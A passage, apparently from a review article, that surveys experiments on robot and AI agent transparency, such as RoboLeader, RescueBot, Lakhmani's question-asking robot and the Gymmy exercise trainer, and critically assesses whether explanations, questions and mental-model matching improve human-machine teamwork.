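| Nikolaidis and colleagues | Gives a reason or a claim about the robot | Estimates adaptability and compliance without reporting them | No messages, so the robot infers from the person's actions |

A small change could add robot-of-human transparency to CommPlan. If the robot asked "Are you going to the left-hand counter?" instead of "Where are you going?", the person would learn what it had predicted and could confirm or correct it in a word.

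Robots that learn people's preferences by asking questions also reveal some of what they have learned. In active learning, a robot chooses the questions whose answers will teach it the most. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot arm helping a person assemble a chair. The robot shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. If both movements pick up the chair leg correctly but carry it to different places, the person can infer that the robot has learned how to grasp the leg but not where to put it. Some methods deliberately choose questions that reveal what the robot has learned, or that are easy to answer. With others, the robot asks only when it is uncertain, which reduces interruptions.

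### What if the machine is wrong about the person?

All three methods depend on a good prior model of the person. If the operator in the route example has already heard about the headwind but believes the river takes only 11 minutes, a message about the ridge is useless, because the drone chose it for an operator with different beliefs.

Unhelkar and colleagues used the same response probabilities for every participant, but acknowledge that people differ. Nikolaidis and colleagues based the robot's starting beliefs on earlier participants in the same table-carrying task, so it had a good idea of what to expect. The robot could adjust its estimates for each new person, but its model did not include the reasons for a refusal, so it could not distinguish a person who refused out of stubbornness from one who had noticed a child standing behind the table.

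*Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) describes some earlier planners that assumed even more, treating the human as fully controllable and cooperative. That assumption would be a poor fit for an operator who may ignore the drone to deal with an ambulance.

Large language models make some of this easier, since a robot no longer needs a fixed list of sentences like CommPlan's. But they don't by themselves provide an estimate of how much an interruption will disrupt a particular person. *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) notes that earlier studies of two-way communication had mostly involved status updates and simple, predefined requests, and had not explored how the form and frequency of messages affect coordination.

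A machine can improve its model of a person by practising with them, for example in cross-training, where the two swap roles. It can also ask questions, but an overconfident machine may never do so. Suppose the drone in the first example estimates a 2% chance of guessing wrongly when the true chance is 20%. It then expects to lose an average of 12 seconds by guessing, less than the half-minute a question would take, so it doesn't ask. It will keep making the same mistake unless the operator notices and corrects it. The drone could sometimes ask during quiet periods even when it was confident. If 4 of its 20 guesses turned out to be wrong, it would have good reason to raise its estimate before the next emergency.

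## Do people perform better when a machine explains itself?

Researchers usually test robot-to-human transparency by showing people different amounts of information about a simulated agent and comparing how well they work with it. In several experiments, people made better decisions when the agent gave reasons for its advice. But the benefit varied with the task, and in one experiment adding a single fact removed most of it.

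In studies where an agent gives advice, researchers usually make some of the advice wrong, because otherwise people could get a perfect score by accepting all of it without reading anything. They then count how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. If the agent is wrong a third of the time, a person who accepts everything will be right two-thirds of the time. People have to beat that score to show that their own judgement improves on the advice.

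### Choosing between an agent's plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second-best. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, which followed the SAT levels. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added its predictions and their uncertainty.

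Performance and trust rose with the amount of information displayed, but workload and response time did not. Chen's group also report in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that their college student participants calibrated their trust best with the fullest display.

An explanation is a good way to catch errors of this kind because it shows the operator what the agent has left out. It would be little help if the error came from a faulty fuel gauge, which the operator couldn't check.

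Chen's group also describe a replication by Stowers and colleagues. Its simplest display already included the agent's reasoning, the second added predictions, and the third added uncertainty as well. Participants again performed best with the fullest display, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took longer to respond, possibly because the layout was different. Mercado and colleagues had used text, a pie chart and changes to the vehicles on the map, whereas Stowers and colleagues put most of the information in a separate area below the map, as text and sliding scales.

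Transparency had greater drawbacks in an earlier experiment. Chen's group report that Helldin and colleagues (2014) showed people the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors behind an automated target classifier. People classified more targets correctly and trusted the system more, but they decided more slowly and had a higher workload.

Showing uncertainty also seems to limit how much trust grows. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two experiments with SAT displays, reports that operators' trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the display included uncertainty. That may be appropriate, since an operator who learns that a drone's confidence in a sighting is only 60% has good reason not to trust it more.

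### How an extra fact undid the benefit

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested simpler advice. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, and an agent called RoboLeader suggested detours around possible hazards. Icons on a map marked the hazards, and messages from the participants' command indicated whether each one was real or had cleared. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the mission. Six of RoboLeader's 18 suggestions over three missions were wrong.

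In the first experiment, participants had no information about a detour except an assurance that it was at least as safe as the original route. Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people, with an average age of 21, to three equal groups. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw the reason, such as fog ahead, and the third saw both, along with how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. The table gives each group's averages.

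| RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (out of 12) | Correct decisions (out of 18) | Trust rating (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 58.6 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| With the reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 61.6 |

People who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the recommendation. Adding the age of the information removed about 70% of that improvement. Both differences were statistically significant, and by the usual conventions the first effect was large (r = 0.55) and the second was medium (r = 0.43).

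The effect on all 18 decisions was less certain. The reason raised the average score by 1.6, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the drop after adding the age was not significant. Most of the suggestions were right, and all three groups accepted nearly all of those, so there was less room for improvement.

The group that made the best decisions also gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings, although the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that saw the age. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, trust and performance rose together, even though that agent was wrong about as often as RoboLeader. A designer therefore can't tell from trust ratings alone whether a display helps people decide.

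Situation awareness was not a good guide to performance either. People who saw the age of the information scored higher on questions about objects and people around the convoy than those who saw only the reason, but they also accepted more bad advice. This may be because the questions did not test what they needed to know, which was whether command had already cleared the hazard.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra information began to overwhelm people. But the group that saw the age did not report a higher workload than the others, and measurements of eye movements and pupil size from 36 participants showed no difference either. The ambiguous times in RoboLeader's messages seem a better explanation. If so, the result is not good evidence that people can use only a small amount of information.

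In a second experiment, participants had information about hazards on both the original route and the detour. RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Adding the age of the information still seemed harmful, since people performed worse and decided faster.

Differences between people mattered more in this experiment. Participants first completed a questionnaire that measured how prone they were to complacency about automation. Chen's group report that low and high scorers did equally well when RoboLeader gave no reasons. When it gave reasons, the less complacent people did better than the more complacent ones, mainly because the explanations appeared to hurt the more complacent group. A complacent operator may assume that a machine that gives a reason has already checked everything.

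Together, the two experiments suggest that the value of an explanation depends on what else the operator can see. The message "There is a headwind over the ridge" is useful to an operator who has no weather map, but it mostly adds reading if the map already shows the wind.

### Watching a robot

Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) studied the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule that carries a squad's supplies. Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the mule on a display. According to Chen's group, each participant used four versions:

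- The basic version showed the mule's location, goal and resources, along with what it had detected around it.
- The next version added the main motive for its current action, such as saving time.
- Another version added predictions, such as when it would arrive and what resources it would have used.
- The fullest version also marked how uncertain the information was.

Adding predictions helped people predict what the mule would do. It also improved their understanding of why the mule acted as it did, compared with the version that gave only the motive. Perhaps a motive such as "saving time" makes more sense to someone who can see the mule's predicted delay. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement.

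These effects were modest. The differences between displays accounted for about 6% of the variation in situation awareness and about 10% of the variation in trust. Participants reported no difference in workload.

The participants didn't have to correct the mule or choose its route, so the experiment doesn't show that their better understanding would have led to better decisions. The added information may also have taken up some of their attention. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues, describes a study of the mule in which people looked at the display for longer when it showed more. People can spend more time looking without feeling that the work is harder, and a soldier who looks at a screen for longer has less time to look for threats.

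### Working beside a robot

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, had 72 people carry out simulated rescues with a virtual robot called RescueBot. The team had ten minutes to find eight injured people and animals and deliver them in a set order. Each participant worked with one of four versions of the robot, 18 people to each:

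- The silent robot sent messages only when it needed help.
- The transparent robot reported its actions and discoveries, such as which area it was going to search.
- The explainable robot added a reason, such as that this was the closest unsearched area.
- The adaptive robot gave each kind of explanation once and then dropped it. In the last five minutes, it sent only the most important messages.

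Every participant did two rescues. In one, the person and the robot each had to deliver four victims separately. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls. Verhagen and colleagues paused each rescue twice to ask participants what the robot had done, what it had found and what it was doing. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

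| Robot | Separate work | Shared work |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

When the work was separate, people had significantly better situation awareness with each of the three robots that reported on themselves than with the silent one. When the work was shared, only the explainable robot had this effect. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people who depend on a robot watch it more closely anyway, so its messages add less. The questions may also be part of the reason, since two of the eight in the shared rescue asked which victims the robot could not carry or identify, and people could learn this from the silent robot's requests for help.

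Participants also trusted the three robots that communicated more, and felt they understood them better, than the one that communicated least. The study found no evidence that giving reasons improved trust or understanding more than simple status reports did. Some of the reasons were not very informative. For example, the robot explained that it had found a victim because it was searching the whole area. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not have added enough to make a difference.

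The robot's style had no significant effect on team performance, a score that combined speed, completeness and the correct order of rescues. Teams with the silent robot ranked lowest on average in both rescues, but with only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

Some indirect evidence suggests a benefit. In the shared rescue, each additional percentage point of situation awareness was associated with 0.27 more points of team performance. At that rate, the 15-point gap in awareness between the silent and explainable robots would correspond to about 4 points of performance. But this is a correlation, and the influence may run the other way, since people who find the rescue easy have more attention to spare for the robot.

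Explanations had a clearer effect on how people shared the work. People let RescueBot deliver more of the victims they had found themselves when it explained its actions than when it was silent. This could make a team more efficient, but Verhagen and colleagues did not measure whether the robot was the better choice each time. RescueBot also asked for help with tasks it couldn't do instead of attempting them and failing, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed a wrong explanation.

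### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, such as flying, driving and military operations. Of 1,575 papers, 17 met their criteria. They sorted the results by the person's task, which explains some of the disagreement between experiments.

| The person's job | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload | Response time |
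|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject an agent's proposals | Better choices in three studies, no effect in one | Only one study measured it, with mixed results | No change | Faster in two studies, slower in one, no change in one |
| Supervise an agent and step in when needed | Mostly better | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one study | Mostly faster |
| Watch only | Rarely measured | Better in one study, otherwise mostly unchanged | Mixed | Little evidence |

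The evidence that explanations improve performance is strongest for decisions about whether to accept a machine's proposal, where an explanation gives the person something to check before acting. None of the studies in the review found that more transparency made these decisions less accurate. The evidence is weakest for people who are only monitoring the machine, partly because their performance is hard to measure when they have nothing to do.

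The review also contains a warning about where to put the information, drawn from three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear power plant operators. In the first two, displays put information about what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled, and the second added spoken reports. Operators responded to problems faster, noticed more of them and felt their workload was lower. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the spoken reports covered which equipment had failed and why.

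In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant during a cold start-up, and two additional screens described its activities. The screens did not improve operators' situation awareness or workload, and operators who had them detected fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. The experiments differed in the kind of agent as well as the layout, so the layout may not fully explain the result. Still, a sensor warning would probably help a drone operator more on the search map than on a second monitor.

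Two earlier reviews were more cautious. Each covered five experiments, with two in common. One review found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, but noted that it might increase workload, because people's pupils had widened in one study. It also found that more information did not consistently improve results. The other concluded that the tests of the transparency models were mostly incomplete or inconclusive. One difficulty was that researchers had interpreted the SAT levels differently, so "level 2" on one display could mean something else on another.

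How researchers measure situation awareness can also affect whether transparency appears to help. In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency improved scores on tests of what people knew, but not people's ratings of their own awareness. Those ratings may reflect confidence, and someone who has missed a fact has no reason to feel less confident.

Their search ended in January 2021, before large language models were widely used to write explanations. An agent that uses one can produce much longer and more varied messages than the short, fixed ones in most of these experiments. This makes the findings about clarity and placement more relevant, but the average benefit may not carry over.

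### From the laboratory to a mission

Twelve of the 17 studies in the review used people without expert knowledge of the job, usually students or members of the public. In the RoboLeader experiments, for instance, participants had about an hour and a half of training. Experienced operators might gain less from an explanation because they could often guess the agent's reason, or they might gain more if their knowledge helped them spot a weak reason that a student would accept. The nuclear experiments show that experts can benefit, but too few studies have used experts to tell which effect is usually stronger.

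The experiments also gave participants time to read. In Wright and colleagues' simulation, the convoy stopped once a participant acknowledged a suggestion and stayed still until they decided. A drone over a flooded valley would keep using fuel while its operator read. Barnes and colleagues' criticism that the SAT experiments tested static moments also applies here. When a mission continues during the reading, the harm from a few seconds' delay may outweigh the benefit of a slightly better decision.

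Another weakness is that all 17 studies compared less information with more, usually by adding each new kind to the previous ones. When people did better with the fullest display, the cause could have been the newest item or its combination with the others. Chen and colleagues had argued that an operator in a hurry might need only the agent's plan and its likely outcome. To test this, researchers would need to show one group predictions without reasons, instead of adding predictions to a display that already gives reasons.

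The agents in Mercado's and Wright's experiments were wrong about a third of the time, much more often than most people would tolerate from a real machine, and this affects whether explanations are worthwhile. In Wright's first experiment, giving a reason cut acceptance of wrong suggestions from 54% to 19%, but raised rejection of right ones from about 7% to 9%. If the same percentages applied to an agent that was wrong once in 100 suggestions, its reasons would prevent about one bad acceptance and cause about six rejections of good advice over 300 suggestions. The small rise in rejections may have been chance, and one bad detour could do far more harm than missing six good ones. Still, a display that helps people supervise an unreliable agent might do little for them with a reliable one, or even make their decisions worse.

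## Does it help when a machine reports its view of the person or asks questions?

Most experiments on transparency have tested only what a machine reports about itself. A few have also had the machine report on the person, as Lyons recommends, or let the person send information back, as bidirectional models require. People tended to like machines with these features more, but there is little good evidence that the features helped people work better. In the experiment that came closest to testing the two features separately, people did slightly worse when the robot asked questions.

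### A robot that asks about priorities

In Lakhmani's doctoral dissertation, *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), 40 people guarded a simulated building while a robot searched it. Their average age was 21, and they had little experience with robots. One monitor showed the street outside. Participants clicked a button to report each person, vehicle, obstacle or intruder, and to indicate whether a person or vehicle was dangerous. A second monitor showed a map, the robot's camera view and messages from the robot.

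Lakhmani varied what the robot reported and whether it asked questions. In every scenario, three icons showed the robot's goal, its reasoning and the outcome it expected. In half of the scenarios, three more icons showed the robot's view of the participant's goal, reasoning and expected outcome. In half of the scenarios, the robot also asked "What is your current priority?" during each event, and the participant chose between keeping information flowing and keeping the robot safe. Each participant completed all four combinations, in varying orders, spending about six minutes on each.

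In Lyons's terms, the first set of icons is robot-to-human transparency and the second is robot-of-human transparency. The participants' answers are a narrow kind of human-to-robot transparency, because participants could only choose between two options and could not volunteer information. Lakhmani acknowledges that this is not a continuous exchange, which was not feasible with this robot.

Lakhmani expected the questions to reduce participants' accuracy somewhat but improve their situation awareness and trust. Accuracy did fall, but neither situation awareness nor trust improved. Each scenario had 28 events to identify, and the table gives the averages.

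| What the robot reported | Robot only informed | Robot also asked |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 27.30 correct, 0.58 missed | 26.28 correct, 1.25 missed |
| Its own reasoning and its view of the person's | 26.58 correct, 1.10 missed | 26.70 correct, 1.05 missed |

Overall, participants identified 26.49 events correctly when the robot asked questions and 26.94 when it did not (p = 0.02). They missed 1.15 events with questions and 0.84 without (p = 0.04). The software counted an event as missed if they did not respond within six seconds. They did not make significantly more wrong identifications when the robot asked questions, so Lakhmani concludes that they ran short of time rather than misunderstood what they saw.

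People made the most correct identifications when the robot reported only on itself and asked no questions. They made fewer when it asked questions or when extra icons showed its view of them. With the icons, they did about as well whether or not the robot asked questions. Lakhmani attributes this to the icons themselves taking time or attention, which removed the advantage of working with a robot that didn't ask.

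These drawbacks are small, since participants identified at least 93% of events correctly in every condition. Whether one more miss in 28 matters depends on the job. It may be acceptable when a person and a robot are planning together, but not when the missed event is an armed man approaching the building. Lakhmani suggests asking this way when a missed event has minor consequences.

### People liked the robot that asked

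Participants rated the robots on five-point scales after each scenario. When the robot asked questions, they found it more lifelike (2.87 against 2.67), more likeable (3.33 against 3.14) and more intelligent (3.91 against 3.67). They did not find it significantly more humanlike or safer.

Lakhmani cites two earlier studies with similar results. In Kühnlenz and colleagues (2013), people found a robot more lifelike when it asked about their mood so it could match its expression to theirs. In Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), people who taught concepts to a robot found it more intelligent and more enjoyable to teach when it asked questions.

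A more likeable robot may get more answers from a busy person. Lakhmani also notes that people tend to go along with a robot they consider intelligent. This can do harm as well as good, because asking questions did not make the robot in this experiment any more capable. If an operator follows a drone's advice because its questions make it seem clever, the questions have made trust calibration worse.

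The questions had no significant effect on most other measures, including trust, workload, reaction time and situation awareness. The workload result does not support the conjecture that two-way exchange relieves overload. Participants performed worse but did not report that the work was harder, so a designer who relied on their ratings would have missed the drop in performance.

The robot's questions did not improve participants' situation awareness. Lakhmani paused each scenario five times and asked participants ten questions about it, and they answered about 67% correctly whether or not the robot had also been asking them questions. This is surprising because one of Lakhmani's questions, "What is your current priority?", was the same one the robot asked.

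The report on the person did not significantly affect any measure by itself. It came closest to helping on questions about what events meant, where participants scored about 77% with the extra icons and 72% without them (p = 0.07). Lakhmani reports the same statistics for questions about what would happen next, but the averages for those were almost identical, at about 43%, so this looks like a copying error. The dissertation's table of trust scores also repeats several averages in different rows, which makes the lack of a significant effect on trust less certain.

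The positive findings also warrant some caution. Lakhmani tested 15 measures, each for an effect of the questions, an effect of the icons and an interaction between them. In 45 such tests, about two would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. Six were significant, but none by a wide margin, and two of those six were for correct identifications and misses, which largely measure the same thing.

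Two conference papers present the same findings. *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on Performance* (Lakhmani, Wright and colleagues, 2019) covers the missed targets, and *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on the Attitudes* (2019) covers the ratings of the robot. They are not independent replications, so counting three studies would overestimate the evidence.

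### Questions whose answers changed nothing

The simulation in Lakhmani's experiment followed a fixed script, so participants' answers could not change what the robot did or help with the task. The robot also never misread the participant's priorities. The experiment therefore measured the burden of answering questions, but not any benefit from a robot using the answers.

The same problem affects the report on the person. People already know their own priorities, so they have little reason to read a robot's account of them unless it might be wrong and the mistake would matter. Lakhmani suspects that participants learned during training what the icons were likely to show and then looked at them only occasionally. The icons might have been worth watching if the robot had misjudged a participant's priority and left a door unguarded as a result.

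Some of the harm may also have come from the layout, not from the exchange itself. Each question appeared on the second monitor, so participants had to look away from the street to answer it, and it replaced the windows that showed messages from command and the robot's current status. Lakhmani suggests letting people answer aloud, or putting the question next to the scene they are watching.

The dissertation is fair evidence that even a simple question can distract someone who is watching for threats. But participants could not correct the robot and had no error to correct, so the results are poor evidence against bidirectional transparency as Chen's group describe it.

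### Should the robot answer back?

*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) reports a later Army experiment in which people again guarded a building while a simulated robot searched it. When somebody entered the area, the robot assessed whether that person was dangerous and whether they were passing by or trying to get in, then asked the participant to confirm its assessment. The robot could be wrong, and a participant who disagreed could choose from three alternatives, one of which was always correct.

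Wright and colleagues compared a "directive" style, in which the exchange ended with the participant's answer, with a "nondirective" style, in which the robot then reported whether it agreed. The labels come from research on how people talk, where a directive speaker is dominant and precise and a nondirective one is friendly and encouraging. They fit the experiment awkwardly, since only the nondirective robot could contradict the participant. Wright and colleagues say the study was arguably about "who has the last word".

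Of the 32 participants, 15 worked with the directive robot and 17 with the nondirective one. Each completed an easier scenario, in which a person or vehicle appeared about every ten seconds, and a harder one, in which the rate doubled.

| Measure | Participant had the last word | Robot had the last word | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People correctly identified | 73.0% | 58.8% | 0.12 |
| Dangerous people correctly identified | 89.5% | 82.4% | 0.23 |
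| Time to identify a dangerous person | 4.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds | 0.06 |
| The same, when traffic was heavy | 4.0 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 0.02 |

All four differences favour the robot that did not reply to people's answers. The robot's communication style made no clear difference to how well people identified suspicious vehicles, which they could recognise at a glance, or stopped vehicles. It also made no difference to how accurately people answered the robot's questions. Wright and colleagues conclude that the robot's reply takes up attention, which does the most harm when the other work is difficult.

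This is plausible, but the statistics are weak. Only the last difference in the table is significant by the usual standard. Wright and colleagues interpret the target-identification results by the size of each difference instead of its p-value, arguing that their groups were too small for real differences to reach significance. But small groups also make large chance differences more common. With groups of 17 and 15, chance would produce a difference of at least half a standard deviation in roughly one comparison in six, and the study made dozens of comparisons. The result justifies repeating the experiment with more people.

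The measures of workload gave conflicting results. People who worked with the robot that replied blinked for longer, which Wright and colleagues take as a sign of greater mental effort, but the other group reported more physical demand. Wright and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the replies made people feel more competent, so the work felt easier even though it took more effort.

Trust did not differ between the groups, although Wright and colleagues had expected people to trust the robot less when it disagreed with them. Ratings of the robot's intelligence and likeability did not differ either. A robot may therefore be able to disagree with people without losing their trust, at least over two short scenarios.

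Full bidirectional transparency requires a drone to show the result of a correction, but this experiment suggests that reading the reply takes attention. However, the exchange had no effect on the scenario, so participants gained nothing from attending to the robot's reply. A drone that answered "I will stay on the west bank" would at least save its operator from checking where it had gone.

Both robots asked questions and accepted answers, so the experiment can't show whether two-way communication is better than one-way. It also can't show that one style suits everybody. Wright and colleagues cite a study by Rau and colleagues (2009) in which Chinese participants trusted a robot more, and were more likely to accept its suggestions, when it communicated implicitly rather than explicitly. German participants were more likely to follow the explicit robot's suggestions.

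People may also not ask questions when a robot can answer them. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment by Fong and colleagues (2003) in which a person guided a robot through a congested area and each could question the other. Most participants answered the robot's questions, though some finished what they were doing first. None of the participants asked the robot anything. They said they could tell how it was doing from its performance, but their comments showed misconceptions about how it worked. A designer who adds a chat box to a drone therefore can't assume that an operator who misunderstands the drone will ask the right question.

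### An exercise robot that adapts to its user

The most favourable evidence for bidirectional transparency comes from Gymmy, the exercise trainer for older adults. Aharony and colleagues call their approach a "transparency-based action" model because the robot acts on what it learns about the user as well as reporting it. They designed three levels:

- At the low level, the robot explains each exercise and counts the repetitions. It chooses the number of repetitions at random.
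- At the medium level, it chooses the number using information that the user gave at the start, and explains its choice.
- At the high level, it also uses the person's performance during the session, and describes what will happen next.

They first tried all three levels with 51 engineering students, who could not reliably tell them apart. They then dropped the medium level and tried the other two with ten more students, all of whom noticed the difference. These students rated the high level more useful (4.0 against 3.5, p = 0.02), but their general attitude to the robot and their ratings of its ease of use hardly changed.

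In the main experiment, 21 people aged 75 to 85 from a residence for independent older people trained with both versions in random order. In the high version, the robot stopped halfway to ask whether the user wanted more repetitions, fewer or the same number. The researchers excluded four people who had not understood the difference between the versions and two who had technical problems, leaving 15.

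| Measure | Low level | High level | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 5.77 | 0.01 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.02 | 6.20 | 0.01 |
| Attitude to the robot (1 to 7) | 6.04 | 6.23 | 0.03 |
| Intention to use it again (1 to 7) | 5.80 | 6.13 | 0.07 |
| Repetitions completed | 65% | 73% | 0.07 |

The users preferred the high level, but the reason is unclear because the two versions differed in more than transparency. The low version chose the number of repetitions at random, while the high version fitted it to the user. If someone managed only five of eight arm raises, the low version might set 14 next, and they would probably find it less useful however clearly it explained itself. A robot that chose a suitable number without explaining why might have received the same ratings as the high version.

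The adaptation also complicates the performance measure, which divides the repetitions a person completes by the number the robot sets. Someone who can do seven repetitions scores 88% if the robot sets eight but only 50% if it sets 14. The robot could therefore raise the score by setting easier targets, even if nobody exercised more or better.

Excluding the four people (one in five) who had not understood the difference between the versions makes the results look more favourable than they would be in ordinary use, because those people might well have rated both versions alike. Ratings of trust, which Aharony and colleagues counted as part of attitude, increased, but not significantly (p = 0.11).

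The experiment does show that a robot can combine adaptation, questions and announcements in a way that older people accept. The robot asked its questions during a break, so they did not compete with the exercise for the user's attention, unlike the questions in Lakhmani's experiment, which competed with the street. Which feature produced the results may not matter to someone who wants to build a good exercise robot, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether a drone should report its view of its operator.

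### Team spirit and shared control

A machine can also talk about the team without giving any information about the task. A 2020 experiment by Guznov, Lyons and colleagues varied both a robot's transparency and its "team orientation", meaning elements intended to make the person feel part of a cohesive team. Greater transparency had benefits and limitations, while the team orientation was ineffective and potentially harmful. This is evidence against the idea that a friendly tone will make up for missing information. It also gives designers a reason to be wary of messages like "We make a great team", which don't tell an operator who is checking the images.

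Reporting a robot's view of the person is more useful when the robot acts on that view. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while it estimates what they are trying to do and helps them do it. For example, someone might use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a cup that is next to a bowl. If the robot wrongly estimates that they want the bowl, it will pull the arm towards the bowl. A display that marks the bowl as the likely target would explain the pull and let the person steer more firmly towards the cup.

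*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) tested visual and auditory feedback for this kind of control, in sparse and rich versions. The study concludes that transparency improves coordination by making the robot's estimate of the person's intent more stable. But showing the robot's full set of beliefs did not consistently improve coordination or trust any further. In the example, a full display might give a 70% chance for the bowl, 25% for the cup and 5% for neither. The study recommends making the robot's estimate of the goal easy to read before adding anything else.

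This is more encouraging for robot-of-human transparency than Lakhmani's results, possibly because the tasks differed. In shared control, people feel the consequences when the robot misreads them, and they can correct it through the controls they are already using, without turning to another screen to answer a question. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

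Language models make it easier to build machines that estimate what a person is thinking and discuss it with them. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Zhang and colleagues had people work in real time with an agent driven by a language model. The person and the agent had interdependent tasks in a shared workspace, and each made their own decisions while inferring the other's state. The agent had one module for these inferences and another for communication.

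That separation is useful because a machine can be aware of a person without telling them, like the drone that sends fewer alerts. The experiment also treats influence as mutual, even without messages. When the agent changes its behaviour, the person revises their view of the agent and acts differently, which affects what the agent infers. For example, if a drone keeps turning back to the west bank, its operator may come to believe it has found something.

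### What would a clean test look like?

None of these experiments isolates the value of bidirectional transparency, because they varied three things in different combinations: what the machine reported, how the person could reply, and how the machine adapted to what it had inferred or heard.

| Experiment | Content | Channel | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakhmani | With or without the robot's view of the person | With or without a two-choice question | None, as the simulation followed a script |
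| Wright and colleagues | With or without the robot's final reply | The same for both groups | None that affected the scenario |
| Aharony and colleagues | More in the high version | Questions only in the high version | Only in the high version |

Adding intermediate versions of Gymmy would solve this problem. The first would choose the number of repetitions at random, and the second would fit it to the user without saying so. The third would also explain the choice, and the fourth would also ask for the user's preference and use the answer. If people liked the second version as much as the third, the explanation would have added little. If they preferred the fourth to the third, they might have valued being asked or simply got a better number of repetitions. To find out which, the researchers could test a fifth version that, without asking, gives each person the same sequence of numbers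 that somebody of similar ability had chosen.

An experiment could test eight versions of a search drone, covering every combination of three features: reporting "You may be overloaded", offering a button for the operator to disagree, and reducing alerts when the drone estimates that the operator is busy. If the drone didn't adapt its alerts, the button would be a placebo, because pressing it would change nothing. Comparing it with a working button would show whether people benefit from correcting the drone or just like being consulted. This comparison matters because people in Lakhmani's study preferred a robot whose questions served no purpose.

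The drone would also have to misjudge its operator sometimes, in ways that affected the search. Otherwise, neither the report nor the button could prevent a mistake, and the test could only show their drawbacks. If the drone misjudged the operator's workload in one period out of five, for example, the researchers could count how often operators noticed, how often they corrected it, and whether the corrections helped them find more casualties. The researchers should also count the casualties that operators missed while reading and replying.

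Finally, the researchers would need to keep the format of the messages the same across versions. If the drone reported on itself through icons on the map but asked its questions in a window on another screen, a poor result might be due to the window rather than the questions. The researchers should test the position and timing of the questions in a separate experiment, in which the drone asks the same question either immediately or at the operator's next quiet moment.

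## Do people's and machines' mental models come to match, and does matching help?

People who recommend transparency often expect it to work by bringing a person's and a machine's mental models closer together. Most experiments measure whether people spotted more targets or trusted the robot more, but not whether either partner ended up with a better model of the other.

Research on human teams gives some reason to think that matching mental models help. The evidence on people and machines is much more limited. One experiment directly compared a person's mental model with a robot's. Practising each other's jobs brought the two models into a close match, without any explanation from the robot.

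### What would count as a match?

In the simplest sense, two models match if they have the same content. For example, the drone's map marks a bridge as closed, and the operator believes it is closed.

But partners can also make compatible predictions when their mental models differ in content. An operator who has watched the drone for a month may expect it to hover near sun-warmed rocks without knowing which temperature setting in the software makes it do so.

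A match can also mean that each partner has an accurate model of the other. For example, the operator knows that the drone's sensors are weaker in the mountains, and the drone correctly estimates the operator's workload. The two models can match in this sense even though they have almost nothing in common.

A team can have one kind of match without the others. An operator and a drone with identical maps will still fail if each expects the other to call an ambulance. The partners also shouldn't always choose the same actions, because then they would both search the same field. The operator's expectations of the drone need to match what the drone will do.

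Models that match can also stop matching. For example, when the operator hears that the bridge has reopened, the operator's map no longer agrees with the machine's. Mental-model synchronisation is the process by which a person's and a machine's models become compatible and stay compatible as the situation changes, so a single test at the end of training can't measure it.

Similarity is also different from accuracy, which means agreement with the facts or, in many studies, with an expert's model. Partners whose models match can both be wrong, as when they share an out-of-date map.

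### A worked example of a similarity score

Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, devised a score that compares a person's model with a robot's. After training, the person goes through the task and chooses what the robot should do at each step. The score is the number of choices that match the robot's policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation, divided by the total number of robot actions in the task. They adapted the idea from a military simulation in which team members listed the right actions for themselves and for each other.

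Suppose a drone's task involves four such choices. An expert's answers are not part of the score, but they can also be used to check accuracy.

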